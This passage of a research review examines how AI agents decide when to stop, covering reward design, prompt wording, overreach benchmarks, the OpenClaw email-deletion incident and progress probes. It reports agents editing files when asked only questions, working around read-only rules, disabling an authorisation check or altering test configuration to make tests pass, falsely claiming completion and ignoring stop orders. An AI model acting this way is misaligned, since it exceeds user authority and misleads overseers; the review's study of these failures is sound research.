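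The version with the bonus stopped too early, and the one without it kept editing images that were already correct. After 500 updates, the original version repaired 61.1% of the images that started out wrong and broke 9.3% of those that started out right. Since about 71% were right at the start, repairs raised its accuracy by roughly 18 percentage points and new errors lowered it by about 7. In one failure, the first image correctly showed four giraffes, but the model counted three and kept making edits to add another, and the final image had five.

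The experiment changed the bonus and the editing penalty together, so it can't show which of them caused the early stopping. It also included only one training run of each kind. The basic arithmetic should apply to tool-using agents too, but the effects may differ in size. A coding agent can often run tests and become nearly certain that its fix works, in which case thresholds of 0.5 and 1.0 would lead to similar behaviour. The difference between the thresholds should matter more for work that is hard to check, such as a written report. Never stopping voluntarily also has different consequences, because an unnecessary edit can spoil only the picture, whereas a coding agent that keeps going may publish something.

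The consequences of reaching a limit also matter. The image model still delivers its latest picture, so it loses nothing by using every edit. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, trained a model on maths problems with a hard cap on tokens, where an unfinished answer scores 0. They compared a reward that only gives 1 for a correct answer with one that also deducts 1 for a wrong answer. With the penalty, wrong answers fell from 18.9% to 10.2% of problems, but correct answers also fell, from 41.4% to 29.4%. The share of responses that hit the cap rose from 36.1% to 58.2%.

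The formula explains this pattern. With $b=c=1$ and a score of 0 for not finishing, a model that is less than 50% sure does better by running out of tokens than by answering. An explicit option to abstain barely helped. The model used it on only 0.6% of these problems, probably because abstaining scored the same as running out of tokens. Chen and Li also warn of a feedback loop, in which a model that attempts fewer problems has fewer successes to learn from. In their simplified mathematical model, a solver that gets 20% of its attempts right recovers only if it initially attempts more than 36% of problems. The result shows that penalising wrong stops can teach a model not to finish, although it comes from maths problems without tools and only one training run with the penalty.

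### Penalties for length and steps

Developers more often put a price on the length of a run than on the stop itself. Kim and colleagues added a length penalty from the third of five training rounds, because their agent's outputs kept growing. If the agent ends its run with a correct fix, it scores

$$R=1-\alpha\,\max\!\left(0,\ \ln\frac{n}{N}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens the model wrote, $N$ is a free allowance and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The count includes reasoning and tool calls but not the tools' outputs. A correct fix in a run that hits a limit on turns, tokens or time scores 0.5. Every failed run scores 0, whatever its length.

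Because of the logarithm, each doubling in length lowers a correct run's score by the same amount. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, for example, a correct run would score 0.93 at twice the allowance and 0.86 at four times. An agent at twice the allowance should therefore double its output again only if this raises its chance of success by a relative 8% or more, such as from 70% to about 76% or from 10% to about 11%.

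Because the penalty applies only to successful runs, it encourages an agent to stop when it has probably succeeded but hardly discourages a struggling agent from continuing. If failed runs also lost points for length, an agent that was unlikely to succeed would do better to give up early. The score of 0.5 for unfinished successes affects the stop signal more directly, because an agent with a correct fix can lose up to half its reward if it keeps checking the fix until time runs out.

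The penalty limited the agent's output without noticeably reducing its performance. Kim and colleagues attribute 90.8% of the final agent's failures on SWE-bench Verified to gaps in its reasoning and only 7% to premature termination. Training as a whole also reduced the share of runs that hit the turn limit, from 31.6% to 9.8%, in a harness the agent hadn't trained in.

However, a length penalty is based on how much the model writes. It may discourage long deliberation and large rewrites, but it does almost nothing to discourage a short command that oversteps the task, even if the consequences are serious. Suppose an agent has written 20,000 tokens, which is already above its allowance, and writes 30 more to push its changes to a shared server. With $\alpha=0.1$, this lowers its reward by about 0.00015.

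A step penalty is based on the number of actions instead of words. In *Bench2Robust*, the first 12 steps are free, and each further step removes 2% of the reward for a completed task, down to a minimum of 30% at step 47. Incomplete work earns partial credit of up to 0.3, so an agent that has done nine of ten required actions scores 0.27, provided it hasn't been repeating itself. The penalty encourages early completion, but after step 47 finishing the task raises this agent's score by only 0.03, which leaves little incentive to finish late.

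Other schemes also move the stopping point. Yang and colleagues describe ThinkPrune, which gives zero reward to any response over a length limit and tightens that limit as training proceeds. Correct answers within the limit lose no reward for their length. LCPO puts a length budget in the prompt and trains the model to respect it, so the stopping point depends partly on the request.

### Ending a chain of reasoning and ending a task

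Much of the research on length penalties concerns chains of reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers. These chains are often longer than necessary. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, cut a model's reasoning short on maths problems and told it to answer immediately. Of the problems it had originally got right, the model still answered over 90% correctly with the first three-quarters of its reasoning, and about three-quarters with the first half.

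They then trained models on a mixture of full and shortened chains. As with Kim and colleagues' agent, the reward favoured shorter answers only when they were correct. On a set of olympiad problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 46.3% less and became 4.6% more accurate.

Ending a task is a different decision from ending a chain of reasoning. A model can stop reasoning about a maths problem at any point and still give an answer, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. An agent's run also contains many chains of reasoning, most of which end in another tool call. A model that learns to think less before each call won't necessarily make fewer calls, and may need more if it plans badly.

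Reinforcement learning can change how much a model writes at each step without changing how many steps it takes. In *ASTRA*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained tool-using models first on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. In their larger model, reinforcement learning raised the average output per step from 192 to 318 tokens, while the number of steps per sub-task stayed at 3.1.

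### Varying the reward in tool-using agents

Tian and colleagues also ran the ablation that comes closest to changing the finishing reward in a tool-using agent. Their runs ended when the model stopped calling tools or reached a limit. They trained the same model with three rewards and kept everything else the same. Let $n$ be the number of sub-tasks, $\hat n$ the number solved and $c$ now the number of tool calls. One reward was recall, $\hat n/n$, which depends only on how much the agent solved. Another was precision, roughly $\hat n/c$, the number of sub-tasks solved per call. The third was the F1 score, which combines the two and simplifies to about $2\hat n/(n+c)$.

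With recall alone as the reward, the number of turns grew rapidly until training collapsed. With precision alone, turns dropped sharply, the agent became too cautious for tasks with several steps, and training later collapsed too. With the F1 score, both the number of turns and training remained stable.

The reward metric determines how likely a call must be to succeed before it is worth making. Suppose an agent has solved three of four sub-tasks in four calls. Under recall, another call is worth making if it has any chance of solving the last sub-task, because a failed call doesn't lower the score. Under precision, the call needs a success rate above 75%, the agent's current average. Under F1, it needs a success rate above 37.5%, half the agent's current score. Precision discourages further calls especially strongly at the start of a run, because an agent whose first call succeeds already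 has a perfect score, which further calls can lower but not raise.

Search agents and other tool users show similar effects. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) compared rewarding only the outcome with rewarding efficiency as well. With the efficiency term, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 2.77 turns with tool calls during training instead of 6.83. Its accuracy fell by 1.1% on average, while a 32-billion-parameter model's rose by 0.9%, so most of the extra calls achieved very little. In *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), removing the penalties for unnecessary tool use increased it only slightly on maths problems but sharply on factual questions.

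Rewarding tool use can also distort behaviour. *OpenReward* (2025) trained a model to judge long answers with the help of search tools. Without a reward for choosing the right tools, the model avoided them and its judgments got worse. When the researchers rewarded correct tool use even if the final judgment was wrong, the model appeared to collect the tool reward without judging well. *SAAS* (2026) argues that a fixed penalty for every search isn't a good solution either, because it also discourages searches that the model needs. It instead penalises all searches on questions the model can answer without searching. On other questions, it penalises only searches beyond the number used in the shortest successful run.

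These experiments provide good evidence that the amount deducted from the reward for each tool call affects how long an agent works. None of them varies only the bonus for a correct finish or the penalty for a wrong one in an agent that edits files and runs commands. The image-editing study comes closer to varying the reward in this way, while *ASTRA* studies a more similar kind of agent. The experiments also don't address overreach, because a call that solves a sub-task is rewarded whether or not the user authorised it.

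### Training on long, hard tasks

The choice of training tasks may matter as much as the reward. The Chinese company Moonshot lists "excessive proactiveness" among the limitations of its Kimi K3 model in the launch post (Kimi, 2026). The model may make decisions the user didn't expect when it runs into a minor problem or an ambiguous request. Moonshot attributes this to training that emphasised long and challenging tasks. It advises developers who need firm boundaries to write explicit constraints into the system prompt or AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents.

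The explanation fits the break-even formula. On a long, hard task there is usually something else to try, so the value of continuing, $V$, stays high. If nobody can answer questions during training, a run that stops to ask one scores 0. A model trained mostly on such tasks could learn to work around every obstacle, and keep doing so when a user would rather be asked.

Still, Moonshot reports no experiment to support this explanation, which is a developer's account of its own model, as is OpenAI's explanation of overreach in GPT-5.6. The habit could also have come from pretraining text or from demonstrations. Researchers could test the explanation by training two copies of one model with the same reward and the same amount of computing power, one on long, hard tasks and the other on short, easy ones. They could then give both the same ambiguous requests and count how often each asks the user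 before acting.

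## How the wording of a request sets the endpoint

An agent's next step depends on both its training and the text in its context. That text includes the user's request, the conversation so far, the developer's system prompt, and often a file of project rules. Any of these can change where the work should end or which actions are authorised (the set $A$), and they sometimes conflict.

### Asking, suggesting and telling

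The verb in a request is the most obvious clue to when the task is finished. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers, compares two ways of asking Claude for better code. If the user writes "Change this function to improve its performance," Claude edits the function. If the user writes "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?", Claude may only suggest changes, even if the user wanted it to make them.

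Many requests are less clear than either of these. Someone who types "can you speed this up?" may be asking whether it is possible or asking the agent to do it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* offers developers a system prompt that tells the model to treat "can you...", "I want to..." and "help me..." as instructions to do the work. The same question can therefore lead to an explanation in one product and a changed file in another.

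A request can also name a result, which makes the endpoint clear but leaves $A$ mostly unspecified. In one of Qu and colleagues' scenarios, the user says that a test is failing with the error "unauthorized" and asks the agent to make it pass. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, rewrote the program's authorisation check so that it no longer checked anything, then reported that the test passed. The agent reached the stated endpoint, but the user would almost certainly have rejected the method.

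Permission to act can carry over from earlier messages. Under the rules Lim and Neo used to judge whether agents had overstepped, an instruction such as "implement the following plan" stays in force until the agent completes it or the user withdraws it. A question asked in the meantime doesn't cancel or extend the instruction. In one of their examples, a user asks a technical question while the agent is halfway through a plan, and the agent answers and edits a file in the same message. They count the edit as authorised, though they call it a close case. If the plan had already been complete, the same edit would have been overreach.

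### When the user only asks questions

Lim and Neo then measured how often agents act on a question without such an instruction. They took 100 real Claude Code sessions from the public SWE-Chat collection and cut each one off partway through. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then played the user and invented the tool results, while the model under test continued as the agent for up to three exchanges. Lim and Neo tested three models in three situations per session, for a total of 900 continuation audits.

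In one situation, the user asked only questions, such as how to deploy the program or why a function was slow. Kimi K3 changed files anyway in 31 of 100 audits, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. All three models had a system prompt with an instruction to make the smallest change that accomplished the request.

In the transcripts, agents sometimes treated a question as a task. One user asked Kimi K3 why it had chosen a silent fallback instead of letting a run fail, and whether that would create a duplicate task. The model agreed with both criticisms and edited three files. In another audit, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered a question about feasibility by building the feature. In a third case, Kimi K3 noted in its reasoning, "This is a question, but it might be inviting a solution". It had considered that the user might only want an answer, but it acted on the less cautious reading without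 asking.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as a change. A second copy of DeepSeek V4 Flash judged the transcripts, and a person checked ten of its verdicts. They agreed on seven, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). In all three disagreements, the agent had edited only comments, Markdown text or a context document. The person considered these edits immaterial, but under the written rules, any edit to a file counted as a change.

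After weighting the sample to match the full set of audits, Lim and Neo estimate that the person would have agreed with 55% of the judge's positive verdicts. If that share held for each model, the rates would fall to roughly 17%, 8% and 3%. Ten cases are too few for such precise corrections, but they show that many of the edits may not have affected the program. Lim and Neo kept the stricter rule, which makes sense for studying how agents interpret requests, because an agent that rewrites a comment in reply to a question has still treated the question as a request for changes.

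The audits started from real sessions so that the models would be less likely to recognise a test and behave differently. When a judge compared transcripts with other real sessions, it picked the continued sessions as more realistic 42% of the time, the sessions they came from 43% of the time, and scenarios an auditor had written from scratch 29% of the time. A model voiced even a possible suspicion that it was being tested in only five of the 900 audits.

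Still, the comparison with the original sessions used only ten of them, and the tested models continued work that Claude had begun. The auditor and the judge also came from the same family as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which could have affected that model's results.

### Stating the limits

Users can also say what the agent may and may not do. Qu and colleagues tested the effect of such instructions with OverEager-Bench, a set of 500 harmless tasks. Each contains at least one trap, an unauthorised action that an agent might find useful or convenient. The researchers started from 101 scenarios of 24 kinds, including file cleanup, deployment and package installation, then generated five variants of each and discarded five duplicates. In every scenario they kept, an agent could finish the task without touching a trap, and a scripted cautious agent triggered fewer traps than a scripted reckless one.

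The full benchmark comprises about 7,500 runs across 15 combinations of four agent products (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands) and six models. Qu and colleagues recorded the agents' shell commands and other tool calls, and compared the files before and after each run. They then applied a fixed set of rules to determine whether any trap had fired.

Two people reviewed 50 of the runs. The rules caught all 19 that the reviewers considered overreach, but also flagged six that they didn't. These six errors came from one kind of scenario, in which a faulty rule could fire if the folder was empty at the end. In one set of 500 Claude Code runs, 11 of the 62 flagged runs came from that kind of scenario, so the published rates are probably slightly too high.

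The experiment on stated limits used a separate set of 76 scenarios, all in Claude Code. Each scenario had two prompts that were identical except for a block headed "Scope of consent", which stated what the user had authorised. The table shows how often the agent overreached with each prompt.

| Model in Claude Code | With the scope statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
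| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

GLM-4.6 had the largest relative change. It overreached in none of the 76 scenarios with the statement and in 13 (17.1%) without it. If the statement made no difference, each of those 13 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the probability of all 13 going the same way would be $2\times 0.5^{13}$, or about 1 in 4,000.

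The paired prompts can't establish Qu and colleagues' conclusion that once a prompt states the limits, agents stop inferring them and instead match their actions against the declared text. An agent that reasons well about what the user wants would also produce the table above, because it should overreach less when the user tells it more, just as the words "stop there" changed the odds in the earlier example of the failing test.

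The 500-scenario benchmark also varies how clearly the prompt states the limits. For GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, the overreach rate was 14.4% with no statement of the limits, 12.2% with a hint in a project file and 11.8% with an explicit statement. For MiniMax-M2.7, the rates were 13.2%, 12.2% and 10.1%. The differences, about three percentage points, are too small to distinguish from chance. An agent that only checked its actions against declared limits should have overreached much less often when those limits were explicit.

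A likely reason for the smaller effect on the full benchmark is that the statement helps a lot in some scenarios and very little in most. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the 76 hand-picked scenarios may have been especially sensitive to it, but they attribute the smaller effect to dilution, since the full benchmark varies four other features at the same time. But varying those features evenly should make the comparison noisier without shrinking the average difference. The results on the hand-picked scenarios were also unstable. With a different random seed, MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the statement was 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

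One run is particularly hard to reconcile with simple matching. OpenHands with GLM-4.6 deleted a file marked "do not delete" and a database script that the user had to keep for compliance reasons, even though the prompt stated what was out of scope.

A prompt that states only some of the limits would better test the theory that agents match text. Suppose a folder contains three files that obviously need protecting, but the prompt names only two. An agent that matches text would spare those two and might delete the third, while one that infers the purpose of the limits would spare all three. Until someone runs this test, the safer conclusion is that a benchmark that writes the limits into every prompt can make agents look more careful than they are with ordinary requests.

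### Rules in a project file

Repeating the same limits in every request is tedious, so many teams write them in a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as a file that Claude reads at the start of every conversation.

Lim and Neo tested such a rule in another of their three situations. The user asked for a feature that required changing a particular file, but the file was read-only. Without any rule about such files, the models tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 audits. This could have been an honest misunderstanding, since a broken setting can make a file read-only.

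Lim and Neo therefore repeated the audits with a project rule that prohibited editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never broke the rule, but Kimi K3 broke it in 13 of 100 audits. In one of these, Kimi K3 acknowledged the rule in its reasoning but treated it as another technical obstacle, concluding, "I need to work around it".

The rule still prevented most of Kimi K3's violations, and it had a far larger effect on all three models than the scope statements in OverEager-Bench had. This may be because it named the exact action the models were about to take. The system prompt had included a general instruction to make the smallest possible change both times, but that evidently hadn't been enough. The rule also changed where the run should end. Since the agent couldn't deliver the feature without breaking the rule, the right response was to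 report the problem and stop with the request unfulfilled.

Project files can also make an agent stop too soon. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in files such as AGENTS.md, and that unclear or conflicting guidance may cause it to pause early. The company recommends telling the model that the user's instructions take precedence over guidelines in a skill file (a reusable set of instructions for a particular kind of task). Developers can also have the model quote the instruction that made it stop. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of an old line in a forgotten file for a lack of persistence.

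### The same request in different products

Each agent product adds its own system prompt, tools and loop to the user's request. OverEager-Bench shows how much these can affect overreach. The table gives the rates for the three models that Qu and colleagues ran in all four products.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
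| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Qu and colleagues divide the products into a permissive group, with rates of 5.4% to 27.7%, and an "ask-to-continue" group, with rates of 0.2% to 4.5%. OpenHands had low rates and still completed 74.8% of tasks, slightly more than any of the others.

The explanation for the gap is less convincing. OpenHands is the only product in the second group, so any other difference between it and the rest could be responsible. Qu and colleagues switched off interactive confirmation in every product, including OpenHands, so prompts asking a person to approve each action can't explain its lower rates. The model may have asked more questions in its replies, or the default system prompt or tools may have encouraged caution. Testing this would require moving one component at a time from OpenHands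 into another product.

The 27.7% figure also needs some caution because two of the paper's other numbers conflict. The paper reports that 91.2% of Claude Code's runs with Sonnet 4.6 had no critical violation, which would leave 44 of 500 runs with at least one, but it counts only 14 critical violations in total. The next highest rate in the permissive group is 16.9%, for Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

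A newer benchmark suggests that OpenHands isn't reliably this safe. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes AuthorizationBench, which researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon built from 286 everyday tasks. They ran four newer models in three harnesses, including OpenHands. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and even the best combination of model, harness and reasoning effort did so in 10.5%. These rates are well above the 0.2% to 4.5% that OpenHands achieved on Qu and colleagues' OverEager-Bench, but they aren't directly comparable because AuthorizationBench used different, deliberately tempting tasks.

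AuthorizationBench also identifies 14 circumstances that led agents to overstep. Five of these, including vague scope and conflicting permissions, came from the instructions. In one of the real cases behind the benchmark, an agent had permission to consult a developer forum about a bug. It posted a reply from the user's account and published sensitive code. The agent apparently took permission to read the forum as permission to post there.

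### Prompts that ask for persistence

Some system prompts are written to keep a model working past the point where it would otherwise stop. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could change the result. This can make it stop when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and carry on. One of OpenAI's suggested remedies is a prompt that tells the model to "persist until the user's intended goal is complete". The prompt allows it to resolve merge conflicts and create draft pull requests, but not to do anything clearly destructive or irreversible.

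A companion prompt tells the model to finish all the preparatory work before asking for approval, so that the user should have something concrete to approve when the next step is to merge a change or publish a site. In the earlier example of a failing test, an agent without these prompts might stop once the test passes, but with them it could reasonably go on to open a draft pull request and ask for approval only before the merge. A user who wanted only a passing test would then have a commit and a pull request to clean up, though neither is hard to undo.

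OpenAI has recommended persistence before, listing it first in its GPT-5.1 guide's advice to developers moving from GPT-5. A version of the recommended prompt that God of Prompt reproduces tells the model to go ahead if an instruction is somewhat ambiguous. If the model answers "yes" to a question like "should we do x?", the prompt tells it to do x as well.

An agent that followed this prompt would often fail Lim and Neo's test with questions, even though it did what its developer asked. Whether this counts as overreach depends on whether the developer's prompt can authorise actions on the user's behalf. Users often can't see that prompt, so they may not know that a question will start the work.

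Anthropic offers developers two prompts that set opposite defaults. The first tells Claude to implement changes rather than only suggest them, and to infer the most useful action if the user's intent is unclear. The second tells it not to change files without clear instructions, and to respond to ambiguity with information and recommendations. Given the same vague request, the same model should make an edit under the first prompt and give a diagnosis under the second.

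Anthropic also suggests a prompt for very long tasks. Claude may start to wrap up its work as it nears the limit of its context window, even when the harness can make room by summarising older messages. The prompt explains this and instructs the model to "Never artificially stop any task early". This corrects one cause of premature stopping, but the instruction is so broad that an agent might also apply it when it should stop and ask about an obstacle.

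Both companies therefore recommend limits as well. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suggests telling the model to ask the user before taking actions that are hard to reverse or visible to others, such as pushing code. To prevent needless work, it also suggests telling the model that a bug fix doesn't require cleaning up the surrounding code. OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Astra may test small changes more broadly than necessary. In its prompt, OpenAI tells the model that once the required checks pass, it should test further only if new changes, failures or unresolved concerns justify it. In its guide to GPT-5.5, OpenAI also recommends stating acceptance criteria and when the model should continue or ask for help.

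The guides draw on the vendors' experience with their own models, but they don't report how much each prompt changes where the model stops. Researchers could easily test this by giving one model the same vague request under each of Anthropic's two defaults and recording whether it ends with a diagnosis, a passing test, a commit or something further. They could then add a persistence prompt to both and see whether the model finishes more of the requested work or only does extra work.

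### Limits that disappear in a long run

A limit works only while it remains in the context and still influences the model. It can disappear when a summary replaces older messages, a step that Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* calls compaction.

In February 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw apparently started deleting emails in bulk from the inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Yue had used the agent to sort a small test inbox and then connected it to a real one. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue recalls having asked it to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and told it "don't action until I tell you to".

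Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the original instruction. The same workflow had worked on the test inbox for weeks. In a screenshot of the conversation, Yue asks at 6:00 pm what is going on, writes "Do not do that" a minute later, and at 6:02 and 6:03 tells the agent to stop. The agent kept issuing commands. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent deleted hundreds of emails before Yue killed its processes.

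Compaction is a plausible cause but not a full explanation, because the messages telling the agent to stop were new and an earlier summary couldn't have removed them. It's unclear from the posts whether the harness didn't pass those messages to the model while it was working, or the model received them and carried on. Yue had also deleted all the "be proactive" instructions that turned up in the agent's configuration files, but Windows Central reports that Yue later wondered whether one had been left behind and hadn't figured that out.

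The agent's own account is weak evidence of whether it had lost the instruction. When Yue asked whether it remembered the instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", according to SmarterArticles. This seems to contradict the theory that compaction had removed the instruction, but Yue had stated the instruction in the question, so a model with no record of it could easily have given the same answer. Tom's Hardware suggests that the agent half remembered the instruction, which would mean that it was only partly lost.

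Limits may be easier to lose than tasks. A summary that omitted the task would soon cause an obvious problem, because the agent wouldn't know what to do next. But if the summary omitted "don't action until I tell you to", the rest would still look like a complete assignment to sort emails into those to keep and those to delete. A user also typically states a limit once, while every email the agent reads is a reminder of the task, so even a limit that survives may have less influence as the transcript grows.

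Repeated summaries make an agent more likely to lose a limit. If each summary had a 95% chance of preserving the limit (an invented figure), it would remain after ten summaries only $0.95^{10}\approx 60\%$ of the time. Persistence prompts could make this worse because they are usually in the system prompt, which normally stays in place when the harness summarises older messages. An agent could then lose the user's instruction to wait but keep the developer's instruction never to stop early.

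Yue's case is a single incident with an uncertain cause, so it can't show how often this happens. A controlled test could give agents the same limit at the start of runs of different lengths, with and without compaction. Researchers could then check whether each summary still contained the limit and whether the agent obeyed it. This would show whether agents that broke the limit had lost the text or ignored it while it was still there.

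Developers can train models to retain instructions, but users can also store important limits outside the conversation. After the incident, Yue's agent wrote the approval rule into its memory file, which effectively survives compaction, according to Tom's Hardware. Similarly, Anthropic's example of progress notes for long coding tasks includes a reminder not to remove tests, alongside the bugs fixed and the next test to investigate. An agent that reads them in a new session learns both the remaining work and the limit on how to do it.

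## How agents judge their own progress and why they stop too soon

An agent that keeps the whole request in its context still has to judge whether its work satisfies the request. It can't observe this directly, so it has to infer it from test results, tool messages, and its own plan and notes. Any of these can suggest that the work is finished when it isn't.

### Signs that the work is done

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix one failing test. The best evidence of success is that the test now passes, because the code has to run for it to pass. But a test may not check every case that matters. If it checks that a login page rejects one expired password, the agent could make it pass by rejecting only that password. A test can even pass without any change to the user's code. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked agents to fix bugs in files that the agents couldn't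 edit. Some agents tried to change `tests/conftest.py`, a file that the test runner loads, so that the tests would run on a substitute copy of the code.

A tool's success message is weaker evidence. "File updated" shows that the editing tool wrote something, but not that the change fixes the bug. Some test runners also finish without an error when the agent mistypes the test's name and no test runs.

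A ticked plan mostly shows what the agent has attempted. An agent may plan to reproduce the failure, edit the function and run the test, then tick all three items even though the test still fails. The plan also omits any work the agent didn't think of, such as fixing a second function with the same bug.

The agent's own earlier summary can mislead it for longer. After the harness replaces old messages with a summary, the agent may see "fixed the login test" but not the test output. If the summary is wrong, the context contains no evidence of the error until the agent runs the test again.

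Running more checks helps, but takes time. According to *Termination Lag* (2026), a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in successful coding runs came after the first correct patch. Agents spent these steps rerunning tests, inspecting the code that calls the changed function and reviewing their edits. Some of this work was needed because the agent, without the benchmark's evaluation, had to find out whether its patch was correct.

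### When the record and the screen disagree

An agent's notes matter most when they conflict with what it observes. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested such conflicts in decision models, which are small models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as "stop" or "continue", without writing any reasoning. The tests used phone screens, a text-based household simulation and a simulated online shop.

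Researchers built five versions of the same situation at each of 1,235 decision points. In one, the log contained an action and the screen showed that it had worked. In another, the log was the same but the screen hadn't changed. The remaining versions added a note claiming success or removed the action from the log. Comparing the versions shows how much each piece of evidence affects the agent's decision.

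They ran four models in all three settings. In each of the 12 combinations, the log entry or the claim raised the probability of declaring success more, on average, than the observed result did. After a failed step with a false claim of success, the models stopped, moved on or bought the product in 53% to 100% of cases. In one example, the agent had turned on the Wi-Fi according to its note, but the screen showed the switch as off. The model gave stopping a probability of 65%.

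These claims came from templates, so the researchers also had a language model write the notes. They showed it the screens before and after actions that had changed nothing, and used a prompt from an existing phone agent to instruct it to write critical summaries. The model still reported success in 78 of 200 cases. Three decision models declared the task complete in 77% to 94% of cases when the summary was false, and in 26% to 48% when it was accurate.

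The researchers created the failures, so the results don't show how often actions fail unnoticed in ordinary use. Full agents can also reason about a conflict or repeat a check, which these decision models can't. But an agent that has lost the original test output is in a similar position until it reruns the test.

### Reporting progress during a run

Wang and colleagues tested whether full agents can report how far along they are at any point in a task. Their first experiment used τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer with phone service. The agent had to end each message with one of four tags to indicate that it was gathering information, was ready to act, had acted but not finished, or had completed the task. To find the correct tag, the researchers replayed the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and checked its state. Before the first action, they accepted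 either of the first two tags because the environment's state is the same in both cases.

Of the 11 models that ran the full set of tasks, four usually left out the tag, and the other seven included it at least 93% of the time. The table shows how often four generations of OpenAI models chose the correct tag.

| Model | Before acting | Partway through | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
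| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

The last two models often wrapped their replies in a data format that the original scoring program rejected, so their figures come from rescoring the replies with the wrapper removed. Under the original scoring, GPT-6 Astra got 0% throughout.

The older models mostly underestimated their progress. Among the five models that did worst partway through, 82% to 90% of the wrong but readable tags were for a stage the agent had already passed. Only 10% to 18% were premature claims of completion.

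GPT-6 Astra tracked unfinished work perfectly but often failed to report completion. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a milder version of this pattern, and every wrong tag that the three models gave after completion named an earlier stage. This may be partly because the benchmark counts most tasks as complete once the phone's settings are right, while a support agent might reasonably wait for the customer to confirm that the phone works. Excluding tasks that end in a transfer to a human, there were 42 checkpoints where the work was complete but the customer hadn't confirmed it, and GPT-6 Astra didn't use the "completed" tag at any of them. The researchers identified confirmations by keywords and don't treat this result as proof of the cause.

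In their second experiment, Wang and colleagues wrote 12 scenarios with fixed conversation histories. In one, a user asks an assistant to move a meeting and then notify the participants. After the move, the correct report is that the task isn't finished. Six of seven models reported correctly more often at the end than at earlier stages, by 29 to 89 percentage points. In most failures, the model gave no report or made a tool call when a report was due. Giving the models the correct stage didn't generally close the gap, which means that much of the problem was in delivering the report rather than identifying the stage.

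False completion claims did become common in one variation, where the researchers removed the tool needed for the remaining step and assigned that step to another system. The task was still unfinished, but the share of checkpoints with a false report of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. The models may have taken "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do. Because the researchers made both changes together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

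### Looking for completion inside the model

A model's hidden states might contain information about its progress that its reports don't reflect, and researchers train linear probes on those states to look for it. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, recorded the hidden states of two open models during 22,714 coding runs and tested the code after every edit. Their best probe distinguished correct from incorrect code with an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.5.

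The probes could also predict, better than chance, whether the code would be correct up to about 25 steps later. Silva and colleagues interpret this as the agent anticipating its future edits. A simpler possibility is that the probes detect which tasks are easy. The researchers put all runs of a given task in either the training data or the test data, which prevents a probe from memorising tasks but not from learning features that easy tasks share. Comparing successful and failed runs of the same task would help distinguish these explanations.

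Models also contain information about how far through a text they are. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that hidden states correlate with position in a chain of reasoning, though less strongly in longer chains.

None of this shows that a model uses the information to decide when to stop. For that, researchers have to change the internal signal and see whether behaviour changes. The results so far are mixed:

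- *How Much is Left?* added the direction found by its length probe to the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems. Depending on the strength and sign, average answers ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, against 227 normally. The direction can therefore control length, but the researchers note that this doesn't show that the model normally consults it. They also didn't compare it with a random direction.
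- *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) tried to increase the progress signal in a model that controls a robot. The change had no effect on the progress estimates in later layers, and the study concludes that the signal can't steer the robot.
- *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) steered a Llama-2-7B agent towards internal states associated with successful steps. Its accuracy rose in preliminary tests, but this concerns doing the task well, not recognising that it is finished.

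Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues provide more direct evidence about the decision to stop. On phone screens where every note claimed success, their probes detected whether the last step had worked, with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.79, while the models' own decisions scored only 0.51 to 0.61. The probes scored 1.00 in the other two settings, but so did a simple classifier that read only the input text, so the phone results are more informative.

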